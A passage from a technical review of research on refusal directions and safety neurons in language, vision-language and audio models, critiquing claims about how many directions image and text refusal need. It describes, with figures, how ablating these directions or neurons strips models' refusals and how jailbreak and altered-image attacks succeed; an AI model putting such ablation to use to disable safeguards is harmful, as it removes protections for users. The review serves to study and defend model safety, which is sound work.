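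Even the final choice may involve several numbers if a refusal can start in several ways. Suppose the scores are 4 for "I", 4 for "Sorry" and 2 for "Sure". Lowering the score for "I" to 0 still leaves "Sorry" ahead, so the model refuses. Preventing the refusal requires changing the scores for both "I" and "Sorry", unless one direction in an earlier layer raises them together. With a single refusal opening, the model chooses between "I" and "Sure", and only the activation's component along the difference between their vectors affects the choice. The yes-or-no argument is therefore strongest when refusals all start the same way. If that argument were the whole explanation, varying the openings should not have made ablation less effective in the chemistry experiment.

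### What to expect from other training recipes

If repeated openings concentrate refusal in a few directions, training on refusals that start differently should make ablation less effective. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on refusals that begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline and explain why. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model refused after the researchers ablated one direction.

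| Model | Standard refusals | Refusals with a topic overview |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6 | 96.7 |

The effect is large and in the predicted direction, but the new refusals were also longer, with the model declining later in the reply. The judge model classified replies as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview could count as a refusal even if the model never declined. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure the number of directions.

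Some training recipes move the decision about whether to refuse away from the first token. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to respond, and its token probabilities change most near the decision. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and the change in their token probabilities on safety prompts stays large well beyond the opening of the response. The first token may indicate little about whether such models will refuse, so any concentration would more likely appear where they write the decision.

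*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse. In all three models, training on examples with written reasoning produced the refusal direction least like the other two. This shows that the training method affects where the direction points, but not how many directions refusal needs.

Wording cannot be the only influence on the number of directions. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama 2 7B: one trained with deliberately disturbed activations, the standard chat model, and one trained with deliberately disturbed input vectors. The first two singular directions held 74%, 54% and 49% of the variance, respectively. After ablation of each model's own refusal direction, the models still refused 17%, 20%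 and 38% of requests. The first two refusal rates are too close to separate, but the model with the least concentrated variance clearly refused most often. This fits the link between concentrated variance and effective ablation, though the cause here seems to be the disturbance rather than the variety of openings.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way to add directions. It trains a model to refuse while the refusal directions found so far are ablated, so the model has to learn new ones. The training refusals come from the original model, so their openings are probably no more varied than before. If the method works as intended, repeated openings do not by themselves limit a model to one direction.

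Labunets' derivation covers only supervised fine-tuning and the loss on the first token. The OLMo 2 1B chat model also went through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, and the account doesn't explain why ablation was more effective after those stages than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Labunets also tested each direction on the same English prompts used to compute it, in one model with about a billion parameters. A stronger test would train several larger base models on refusals that differ only in their openings, then plot ablation curves on new harmful prompts. If the account is right, the curves should flatten at a higher k for models trained on more varied openings.

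## Does harm shown in images need more directions than harm stated in text?

Vision-language models sometimes comply with a harmful request in an image that they would refuse in text. In August 2026, Li and colleagues argued that this happens because refusals of harmful text depend on about five directions, while refusals of harmful images depend on at least 50. Their figures don't support either number. In the one model where they included random directions for comparison, ablating a single direction produces most of the effect on image refusals, and ablating the five text directions barely affects refusal. Their other main finding, that individual neurons matter more for refusing text than for refusing images, has better support.

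### Separating the image from the request

Li and colleagues studied ten models from six families, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Six of the models attach an image encoder to an existing language model, and the other four were released as natively multimodal.

These models always receive images together with some text, so it is hard to tell which caused a refusal. The researchers therefore paired every image with the same neutral request, which says that the image shows an activity and asks the model to "List steps in detail to perform this activity." Because the text is the same each time, any difference in refusal rates between sets of images must come from the images.

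They used this request with 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe images. The harmful images came from a pool of 21,211, which two language models had scored for how harmful each image was and whether it showed an activity with steps. About one in nine passed. The safe images came from general photo collections.

A second dataset uses images from other sources to test whether the results carry over. It starts from 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. Each request appears in 24 versions, which combine three types of wording with eight image conditions. The conditions include no image, a blank image, an ordinary photo, a harmful image and a picture of the written request.

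When the text was harmful, the image usually made little difference. With a neutral request and a harmful image, refusal rates ranged from 10% in GLM-4.1V to 93% in Qwen3.5 9B. They rose to between 62% and 100% when the harmful request was written in the image. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on text, including text the model reads from an image.

Images can also change refusal without showing anything harmful. When Qwen2.5-VL received an unrelated safe question, it refused 18.6% of the time with a harmful image and 18.4% with an ordinary photo. Adding a blank white image to harmful requests raised refusal from 86% to 96% in Qwen3-VL 2B and lowered it from 79% to 72% in GLM-4.1V. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in three of five models, a blank image shifted the component along the refusal direction before the model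 began its answer. Comparing text alone with images and neutral text therefore also captures the effect of having an image at all.

### The search for safety neurons

A neuron in this study is a single number that a layer computes, such as one entry of an attention layer's output. Each model has roughly a million candidates, and the researchers narrowed them down in two stages.

In the first stage, they trained linear classifiers to separate harmful inputs that the model refused from safe inputs that it answered. They kept neurons whose scores were more than three standard deviations from their layer's average. This left 1,800 to 2,300 neurons per model, of which they tested up to 500.

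In the second stage, they replaced each neuron's value with its average on safe inputs, and measured how much this lowered the probability that the reply would start with the first token of a stock refusal. They averaged the drop over 250 harmful inputs and compared it with the drops for 300 control neurons:

Z = (average drop − average drop for controls) / (standard deviation for controls)

Suppose replacing one neuron lowers the probability by 0.03, while replacing a control neuron lowers it by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Then Z = (0.03 − 0.001) / 0.004 = 7.25, far outside the normal range. Li and colleagues also corrected for testing many neurons at once.

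Some neurons start to matter only when others stop working. To find these backups, the researchers fixed all the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and repeated the search, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL, the rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 text neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38–78% of the eventual total.

The researchers confirmed 48 to 130 neurons per model for harmful text but only 0 to 9 for harmful images, although they searched one more type of component for images. The table shows both counts and what happened when they ablated each set by fixing its neurons at their safe averages. The refusal rates are for harmful images with the neutral request, and the last two columns give changes in percentage points.

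| Model | Text neurons | Image neurons | Refusal before ablation (%) | Text neurons ablated | Image neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 105 | 1 | 62.1 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 48 | 4 | 56.3 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 92 | 3 | 89.2 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 73 | 1 | 88.7 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 9 | 93.4 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B Thinking | 130 | 8 | 50.8 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
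| InternVL3.5 8B | 82 | 5 | 57.8 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 77 | 9 | 55.4 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 123 | 0 | 89.1 | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 51 | 0 | 10.4 | +0.2 | – |

Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful images by about 20 points on average, while ablating the image neurons raised it in six of the eight models that had image neurons. Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal of directly harmful requests even more, by 43 points on average, while ablating the image neurons changed it by about 1 point. General ability hardly suffered, with scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU moving by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

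The two zeros in the table mean different things. GLM-4.1V refused only 5.7% of the harmful images used in the search, so there was almost no refusal to trace. Gemma 4, scored by keywords, refused more than 90% of them, yet none of its neurons passed the test.

### What so few image neurons can mean

A low count could mean that refusing images depends on many neurons with small individual effects. The search tests neurons one at a time, so it would miss these neurons even if their combined effect were large.

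In Qwen2.5-VL, the image search found only one neuron. It is in a type of component that the text search did not cover, so the image search missed all 105 neurons found with text. Together, those 105 neurons reduced refusal of harmful images by 24.5 points, though on different images from those used in the search.

A search finds more when it does not require each neuron to have an effect of its own. *SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ranked the neurons in each layer by how strongly they contributed to the layer's output on harmful inputs, took the top 3%, and excluded those that also ranked highly on ordinary inputs. Suppressing the whole remaining set for images raised the share of harmful replies from 29.7% to 59.1% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 33.7% to 51.4% in VITA-1.5. Suppressing the same number of random neurons changed that share by less than 4 percentage points. The study did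 not pair every image with the same neutral request, so part of this effect may come from the text.

Some of these neurons also matter for other kinds of input. When Yu and colleagues suppressed only the neurons shared by their text, image and audio sets, the share of harmful replies to the same image prompts rose by 22 percentage points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 17 in VITA-1.5. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) also reports moderate overlap between the safety neurons for risks in text and risks in images.

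One of Li and colleagues' results fits poorly with the idea that image refusal is always diffuse. In Qwen2.5-VL, ablating the single image neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on held-out images from the dataset used in the search, while ablating all 105 text neurons lowered refusal of held-out text requests by only 21 points. But ablating the image neuron had no effect on refusal in the second dataset. Li and colleagues suspect that the image neurons respond to surface features that recur in the first dataset, where 82.5% of the harmful images came from a single source, BeaverTails-V.

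### The direction sweep in Qwen2.5-VL

The claim about 5 and 50 directions comes from a separate experiment, in which Li and colleagues ablated the top k directions from their generalised eigenvalue decomposition. They used the best single layer for each kind of input, which in Qwen2.5-VL was layer 12 for text and layer 20 for images. As a control, they ablated k random directions and averaged the results over five draws.

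The table gives the change in the refusal rate in percentage points. The net columns show the effect of the chosen directions minus the effect of random ones.

| k | Text, chosen | Text, random | Text, net | Images, chosen | Images, random | Images, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −33 | −7 | −26 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −4 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −5 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
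| 20 | −6 | −2 | −4 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −4 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

Li and colleagues focus on the change from k = 5 to k = 50. The effect of the chosen directions on image refusals grows from 33 to 53 points, while the effect on text refusals grows only from 5 to 6. With the control subtracted, the effect on image refusals grows from 22 to 28 points, and they conclude that the difference between text and images remains.

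The net figures for the other values of k, which follow by subtraction from the same published results, are evidence against this reading. The net effect for images is already 25 points at k = 1 and stays between 22 and 28 points throughout. Comparing only k = 5 with k = 50 suggests growth because the net effect is smallest at k = 5 and largest at k = 50. It grows by only 3 points between k = 1 and k = 50, and does not grow between k = 5 and k = 20.

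Most of the growth in the unadjusted curve also occurs with random directions. From k = 1 to k = 50, the effect of the chosen directions increases by 23 points and the effect of random directions by 20. Ablating 50 random directions cut refusals of images by 25 points, compared with 3 points for text, even though those directions contain little more than 1% of an activation's squared length on average. Refusals of images in this model seem easy to disrupt, so the curve could keep falling even if not all 50 chosen directions carry safety behaviour.

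Subtraction assumes that the disruption and the specific effect of the chosen directions are additive, which may not be true if refusal is close to zero by k = 50. Ratios avoid this assumption and lead to the same conclusion. The chosen directions have six times the effect of random ones at k = 1 and about twice the effect at k = 50.

The differences may also come from very few images. Li and colleagues do not give the size of the test set, but all seven figures for the chosen image directions match whole numbers of images out of 30 (9, 10, 10, 12, 11, 16 and 13). If there were 30 test images, the rise in the net effect from k = 5 to k = 50 would be about two images.

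### The text directions barely affect refusal

The text curve flattens at about five directions, but the net effect of ablation never exceeds 5 points. Qwen2.5-VL refused about 91% of harmful requests without an image in the behavioural tests, so the ablation leaves nearly all text refusals in place. The flat curve therefore does not show how many directions refusal depends on.

Refusal in this model can fall much further. Ablating the 105 text neurons cut refusal of directly harmful requests from 85% to 13%, averaged over the eight image conditions. Most of what produces those refusals must therefore lie outside the directions in the sweep, or recover after an ablation at one layer. Adding directions did not help, since by k = 100 refusal had fallen by only 7 points, while the model's perplexity on ordinary text had risen by 64%.

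One likely reason is that ablating only at layer 12 lets later layers restore the component. Arditi and colleagues prevented this by removing their direction at every layer and token position.

The choice of directions may be another. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, give the full formula for a decomposition that may resemble the one Li and colleagues used:

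C_m u = λ C_b u

C_m and C_b are the covariance matrices of the harmful and harmless activations, computed after subtracting each group's own average. This version therefore compares only the spread of the two groups, not their averages.

Suppose the means of the harmful and harmless inputs are 10 units apart along one axis, where both groups have a variance of 1. Along a second axis the means are equal, but the variance is 4 for harmful inputs and 1 for harmless ones. The ratios of harmful to harmless variance are 1 and 4, so the method ranks the second axis first, although the first separates the groups almost perfectly. If Li and colleagues also centred each group separately, their top text directions could leave out most of the difference in means, the direction that has worked best in text-only models.

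Fu and colleagues applied their method to images and text separately and kept 256 directions for each. They fixed that number in advance and used the directions to make models safer, so 256 is not an estimate of how many directions refusal needs.

### The other models

Li and colleagues ran the sweep on four more models. The table shows the change in refusal at k = 5 and k = 50, without subtracting a control.

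| Model | Text, k = 5 | Text, k = 50 | Images, k = 5 | Images, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | −5 | −6 | −33 | −53 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | −7 | −9 | −7 | −42 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | −2 | −7 | −4 | −19 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | −3 | −8 | −13 | −22 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | −48 | −52 | – | – |

The effect on images grows by 9 to 35 points in the four models with image results, and the effect on text grows by 1 to 5 points in all five models. Only Qwen2.5-VL has a published control, in which the effect of random directions grows by 14 points over the same range. If the other models are about as easy to disrupt as Qwen2.5-VL, random directions alone could explain the 15-point growth in Qwen3-VL 8B and the 9-point growth in the 32B version.

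Qwen3-VL 2B provides the strongest evidence that harm shown in images needs many directions. The effect on images grows from 7 points to 42, more than random directions would explain if they behaved as they did in Qwen2.5-VL. But this is the smallest of the ten models, and in the text-only Qwen3 family, random ablation disrupted the smallest version most. A random control for this model would be the most informative addition to the study.

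The text results don't consistently level off at five directions either. In Qwen3-VL 32B, the text effect at k = 5 is 38% of its size at k = 50, compared with 59% for images, so the extra directions increase text refusals proportionally more than image refusals. These percentages are imprecise because the effects are small, but the same is true of the evidence that text needs only five directions.

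GLM-4.1V is the only model where the text directions have a large effect, lowering refusal by 48 points at k = 5. Increasing k further changes refusal little, so a count of five or fewer is plausible at the layer tested. But the model refused too few harmful images for Li and colleagues to measure the image side of the comparison, so no model in the study has both an effective set of text directions and a result for images.

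All four models with image results are also versions of Qwen that add an encoder to an existing language model. The evidence for at least 50 image directions therefore covers only one model family and one way of building a vision-language model, while the neuron counts cover six families and both ways.

### Problems with scoring and the choice of images

The sweep uses keyword scoring, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of 17 stock phrases. One of these is "not appropriate", so a reply that says the activity in a picture is not appropriate and then lists the steps anyway would count as a refusal. When Li and colleagues ablated the text neurons, the change in refusal measured by a judge model was between 0.09 and 1.88 times the change measured by keyword scoring, depending on the model tested. The researchers did not publish judge scores for the sweep.

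The sweep also seems to use images from the dataset that is mostly BeaverTails-V, since Li and colleagues left out GLM-4.1V for refusing too few of those images. A single neuron accounted for 40 points of refusal in Qwen2.5-VL on this dataset but had no effect elsewhere. The first image direction, which accounts for 30 points, may likewise depend on a feature of this dataset. Li and colleagues report no test of whether the directions work on other images.

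They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the dimensions used for visual safety from those used for images in general. Activations may simply vary in more ways when the input is a photograph, harmful or not.

### Evidence that text and images share a direction

An experiment with more closely matched inputs gives a much lower number. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) used pairs of inputs that differ in one word or one image region to study how three vision-language models judge whether a situation is safe. The direction computed from the text pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the direction computed from the image pairs, about the same as the similarity between directions computed from two random halves of the same data. A direction computed only from image pairs changed the models' verdicts on text pairs, and vice versa.

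Steering with the text direction also affected longer answers, raising the share that warned of a risk from 42–53% to 60–82%. Steering with random directions gave 46–48%.

The result does not show that one direction controls refusals of images, because it concerns judgments of safety, and text-only models can judge a request harmful and still answer it. But it makes it less likely that images need many more directions than text. So does the finding in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) that refusal directions taken from text also make models refuse unsafe images. Many of the directions that separate BeaverTails-V from general photo collections may have nothing to do with harm, because those sets differ in much of their other content, whereas editing one region of an image keeps most of its content the same.

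### How much of the claim stands

In nine of the ten models, the search found many neurons that each measurably affected refusal of harmful text, but very few that each did so for harmful images. The tenth, GLM-4.1V, refused too few images to tell. Ablating the text neurons also reduced refusals of images in those nine models, so the difference in counts does not show that the two kinds of refusal use separate mechanisms.

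The evidence does not support the claim that images need at least 50 directions and text about five. In Qwen2.5-VL, a single direction produces nearly all of the effect on images that remains after subtracting the control, while text directions have little effect at any number up to 100. Images may still need more directions than text in some models, and Qwen3-VL 2B is the best candidate. To find out, researchers would need to ablate at every layer, start from text directions that stop refusal, and run random controls on each model with images from several sources.

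## What could a high count for one modality mean?

Suppose a better-controlled experiment confirmed that refusing harmful images takes many more directions than refusing harmful text, perhaps in Qwen3-VL 2B, the best candidate so far. That result would have at least four possible explanations, most of them compatible with a single refusal direction, so it wouldn't show that the model has a complicated mechanism for visual safety. The evidence so far favours a refusal direction that text and images share and that harmful images activate only weakly. There is much less evidence about how many directions a model needs to recognise harm in a picture.

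### Four explanations

A high count for images may only reflect that images vary more than text. Photographs of the same activity differ in lighting, viewpoint, background and the people shown, so any visual concept, even a harmless one such as sport, might take many directions. If so, a sweep for a harmless concept of similar variety should also give a high count.

The count for images may also be high because the harmful images mix many kinds of harm. The set that Li and colleagues used covers 21 categories, and a picture of a weapon has little in common with a picture of drug use. If each kind of harm has its own direction, the count should fall when researchers test one category at a time. But the 900 harmful text requests in the same study came from three collections that also mix kinds of harm, so variety alone doesn't explain why the count is high only for images.

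The model may also never have learned to base refusals on what an image shows. A method set to find 50 directions will return 50, whether or not the model uses them. If the model has no refusal mechanism for images, the method would return directions for features that happen to accompany harmful images, such as dark scenes. Ablating those directions should then affect refusal little more than ablating random ones, and a refusal direction computed from text should not separate harmful images from safe ones.

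Finally, text and images may share a refusal direction that is hard to detect in images. Adding an image to a prompt may move every activation by roughly the same vector, whatever the image shows. If this offset is large, it can hide the smaller difference between harmful and safe images. The text direction should then work on images once researchers subtract the offset.

### Refusal directions from text also work on images

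D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini tested the masking explanation in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. They computed a refusal direction r from written requests and used it to steer vision-language models that were captioning safe and unsafe images. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they amplified whatever component the activation already had:

h′ = h + α(r·h)r

Steering moves an activation towards refusal if its component is positive and away from refusal if it is negative. In the first three models tested, this made the model refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones at most layers, but it also caused many mistaken refusals. At layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B, the steered model refused 96.4% of the safe images.

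This happened because the activations for safe and unsafe images both had large positive components along the refusal direction. Suppose the component is 0 for harmless text and 10 for harmful text, and an image adds 8 regardless of its content. A safe image might then have a component of 8 and an unsafe one 11. With α = 1, steering doubles these to 16 and 22, and the model refuses both. If we first subtract 8, the components are 0 and 3, so steering leaves the safe image at 0 and moves only the unsafe one towards refusal.

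To estimate the offset, D'Incà and colleagues averaged the activations for 128 randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content. Averaging over eight such images gave nearly the same results. They subtracted this average before measuring the component along r, and steered only if the result was positive. They steered at one layer per model, chosen without using harmful images, and limited the strength so that activations stayed close to those seen with text.

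The table shows the percentage of safe images refused, then the percentage of unsafe images refused.

| Model | No steering | Steering without centring | Steering with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
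| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

Centring made a large difference in Molmo2 and InternVL3.5, where steering without it made the model refuse most safe images too. It was much less necessary in the two Qwen models, where the gap between the two refusal rates was wider without it (83 percentage points compared with 76 in Qwen3-VL, and 61 compared with 51 in Qwen3.5). The masking explanation is therefore weakest in the Qwen family, the only one in which Li and colleagues swept image directions.

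Steering with the text direction also increased refusal on video. On a benchmark that pairs unsafe videos with harmless-looking requests, refusal rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL and from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. LLaVA 1.5 13B, an older model with weak safety training, refused only 33 of the 100 malicious written requests, but a direction computed from those 33 refusals still raised its refusal of unsafe images by 28 points.

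These results are evidence that harm in images has some connection to refusal. The method steers an activation only if it has a positive component along the text direction, so it can distinguish unsafe images from safe ones only if they differ along that direction. The models refused few unsafe images before steering, which suggests that the difference was too small to trigger a refusal.

But these are steering results, so the way the models refuse images without steering could still depend on other directions. In one model, Qwen3.5, steering also lowered accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, from 50.8% to 38.2%.

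### How an offset could raise the count

Subtracting the same vector from every activation doesn't change the difference between two group averages or the spread within each group. So if a method finds directions by comparing these quantities for harmful and safe images, a constant offset can't make it miss one.

The offset can, however, make the groups look closer together on other measures. D'Incà and colleagues measured separation using each activation's cosine similarity with r, which depends on the activation's length. Suppose a safe image's activation is (7, 42) and an unsafe image's is (10, 42), where the first entry is the component along r. Their cosine similarities with r are 0.16 and 0.23, a gap of 0.07. Subtracting an offset of (8, 40) gives (−1, 2) and (2, 2), with similarities of −0.45 and 0.71, a gap of 1.15. The components along r differ by 3 both before and after the subtraction.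 Part of the improvement in their separation score may therefore come only from dividing by shorter lengths, though this does not affect the refusal rates in the table.

An offset could still raise the count from an ablation curve. If images have an average component of 8 along a direction, setting it to zero may disrupt refusal just because that state never occurs with an image. Each further direction with a large average component could add to the disruption, and the curve would keep falling even if those directions had nothing to do with safety.

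The count could also rise without the model gaining a new direction, if images weaken the refusal signal as well as shifting it. The earlier table of activation differences has singular values 10, 3, 1 and 1, which give a stable rank of 1.11, and it needs two directions to reach 95% of the variance. If the largest value falls from 10 to 3, the squares become 9, 9, 1 and 1. The stable rank rises to 20/9, or 2.22, and reaching 95% takes three directions.

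*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) found evidence of this kind of weakening. Inputs other than text reduced the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the text refusal direction. The further an input moved the activations away from those for text, the weaker the separation was and the more often attacks succeeded. Counteracting this drift with a fixed-strength intervention restored the separation and made the models safer, which suggests the drift was a cause of the problem.

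*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports something similar in omni-modal models, which handle several kinds of input. The refusal vector became shorter in the middle layers, but part of its direction was common to all modalities. The researchers extracted this common direction with singular value decomposition and trained small add-on networks to set the steering strength along it for each input. Refusal of harmful inputs rose from 69.9% to 91.2%. Singular value decomposition always returns a leading direction, so finding one is not evidence that the modalities share it. The rise in refusals is better evidence, though the trained networks may account for part of it.

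### Which way do images push?

In the example with Gemma 3, images shifted activations towards refusal. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, found a shift towards compliance. They ran the same prompts with and without an image in five models and measured how the activations moved at three layers in each. Harmless images and jailbreak images moved them in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.99. This is good evidence for an offset that depends mainly on the presence of an image.

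The shift also overlapped with the direction that leads from refusal to compliance in text. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.35 and was positive in all 15 combinations of model and layer. Of 63 prompts that LLaVA 1.5 7B refused as text, it refused only 16% with an image. Subtracting the average shift for harmless images at layer 16 raised refusal to 62%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length had no effect.

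Those rates come from searching for refusal phrases at the start of the reply. Yin and colleagues also had another language model judge the replies. By that measure, the refusal rate with an image was already between 81% and 95% across the tests. Subtracting the shift raised it by an average of only 8 percentage points, compared with 41 under phrase matching. The image may mostly have changed how the models worded their refusals. The average shift still had a larger effect than a random vector in 13 of the 15 cases under the model's judgements.

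The two studies do not necessarily conflict. D'Incà and colleagues measured where image activations lie along the refusal direction, while Yin and colleagues measured how far an image moves the activation for a given prompt. The studies also used different models and requests, and a blank image shifts the component along the refusal direction in some models but not others. A shift either way could mask harm. If images shift activations towards refusal, steering makes the model refuse safe images as well. If they shift activations towards compliance, harmful images may fall below the threshold for refusing.

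### What speech adds

Speech is another test of whether models share a refusal direction between modalities. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, found that some steering methods developed for text models failed on spoken requests when the vectors were computed from speech. A refusal vector derived from text did increase refusals of harmful spoken requests, so the study is evidence for transfer from text to speech.

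Lin and colleagues tried two kinds of steering vector computed from speech in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, and both made the models somewhat less safe. They attribute this to the way speech activations are arranged. In a two-dimensional plot, harmful and safe speech formed separate groups at every layer, whereas harmful and safe text overlapped in early layers and separated later. They conclude that steering with speech activations is not workable.

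A reversed sign is a simpler explanation for one of the two failures. The researchers added the safe average minus the harmful average, which is the reverse of the usual refusal direction. Adding it should move a harmful request towards the safe average and so reduce refusals. Attacks did succeed more often, so the result gives no reason to think that speech lacks a refusal direction.

The other vector pointed the right way, from harmful requests that the model answered to ones it refused, so its failure is more informative. But it came from only 100 harmful requests. Qwen2-Audio refused 62% of such requests in the main evaluation, which suggests about 60 refused requests and 40 answered ones. The two groups may also have differed in topic. Seeing separate groups in a plot is not evidence against steering, because any two groups with different averages define a direction.

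*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026), a later study, did find a direction computed from speech that works. It used 588 harmful requests read aloud by a synthetic voice, each matched with a harmless one about the same subject. Foo and Lee measured how much more likely the first token of the model's reply was to begin a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", than an opening such as "Sure". In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, this measure averaged 6.85 on a logarithmic scale, and ablating the speech direction at layer 16 lowered it to −0.25.

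Ablating the text direction while the model processed speech had 99% of that effect, though the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.76. If refusal depended on the whole speech direction, ablating the text direction would remove only 58% (0.76²) of the component along the speech direction. The much larger effect suggests that refusal depends on the part the two directions share. In the reverse test, ablating the speech direction had 73% of the text direction's effect on written requests.

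Refusal seemed to depend on the language model more than on the point where speech enters it. Ablating 16 directions at that point lowered the preference for refusing by only 0.14. Blanking the audio encoder's output lowered it by 4.7, so the model was using the audio.

The size of the effect depends on which harmless prompts are used for comparison. The original harmless requests followed templates while the harmful ones were more natural, so the direction partly captured a difference in form. When Foo and Lee recomputed it with natural harmless prompts, the drop at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. The first token also doesn't reliably predict the whole reply. Ablation reduced the preference for refusing by a similar amount in Qwen2.5-Omni and another audio model, DeSTA2.5, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's.

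Speech is also much closer to text than a photograph is. Every clip was a word-for-word reading, so the model may have converted it into something like an internal transcript and processed that as text. The ablation kept 75% of its effect on 47 clips with reworded requests, so shared wording does not fully explain the effect, but those clips were still spoken language. The closest visual equivalent is a picture of a written request, which models refuse more readily than a photograph of the harmful activity.

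### Evidence for separate structure

The strongest case for separate structure in text and images comes from a defence that treats them separately. In March 2026, Fu and colleagues built one subspace from the image tokens most relevant to successful attacks and another from the corresponding text tokens. While the model replies, the defence removes each subspace from a copy of the activation and combines the two results. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL when they used only one subspace, rounded to whole numbers.

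| Attack | No defence | Text subspace | Image subspace | Both | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | 20 | 11 | 14 | 7 | 22 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 36 | 27 | 17 | 9 | 36 |
| Altered images, toxic replies | 61 | 46 | 16 | 5 | 64 |
| Altered images, jailbreaks | 73 | 30 | 27 | 11 | 73 |

The text subspace was more effective on JailBreakV, where much of the attack is in the wording. The image subspace was far more effective against images with small pixel changes designed to provoke toxic replies. Using both worked best every time. LLaVA-OneVision, the other model tested, showed the same pattern. The gain from using both suggests that the two subspaces contain some different harmful directions, since adding the second should otherwise have made little difference.

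However, the subspaces might differ for reasons unrelated to safety. *When Vision Becomes Text* (Ou, Song et al., 2026) measured how much of the variation in image tokens lies in the subspace generated by the text tokens of the same prompt. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, the share rose from under 2% in the first layer to between 21% and 40% in the last, depending on the dataset, so most of the variation still lay outside the text subspace. A prompt had only about 30 text tokens, so this is not a limit on what text in general can represent. But it suggests that subspaces built separately from image tokens and text tokens would differ even for a harmless concept.

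The defence also removes directions in which attacks vary unusually strongly, and these may not be the directions the model uses to refuse. An image with altered pixels can steer a reply without showing anything harmful. The results suggest that text and image attacks affect the activations differently, but both could still work by suppressing the same refusal direction.

*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared how the layers of Llama 3.2 11B Vision respond to harm in text and in images. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between activations for pairs of harmless requests and for pairs in which one request was harmful. With text, the two kinds of pair began to differ at about layer 9, and the gap was largest near layer 20. When the harm was in an image, there was no clear gap from layer 9 to layer 20. The researchers conclude that the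 layers that recognise harmful text are inactive for harmful images.

The result fits the explanation that no trained mechanism reads images, but a large offset shared by harmful and harmless image inputs could also produce it. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless inputs differ by 3 along one direction and share a perpendicular component of 4 for text and 40 for images. The text activations (0, 4) and (3, 4) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while the image activations (0, 40) and (3, 40) have a similarity of 0.997. The difference between harmful and harmless inputs is the same size in both cases, but the larger shared component brings the cosine similarity for images close to 1.

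Li, Yao and colleagues then trained small additional inputs that made the model refuse harmful images, without changing its weights. Refusal of harmful image requests rose from 25% to 82–84%. The training images covered only four kinds of harm, but refusal also rose for other kinds. With one version of the added input, refusal of requests that violated privacy rose from 35% to 93%, while mistaken refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0.25% to 0.5%.

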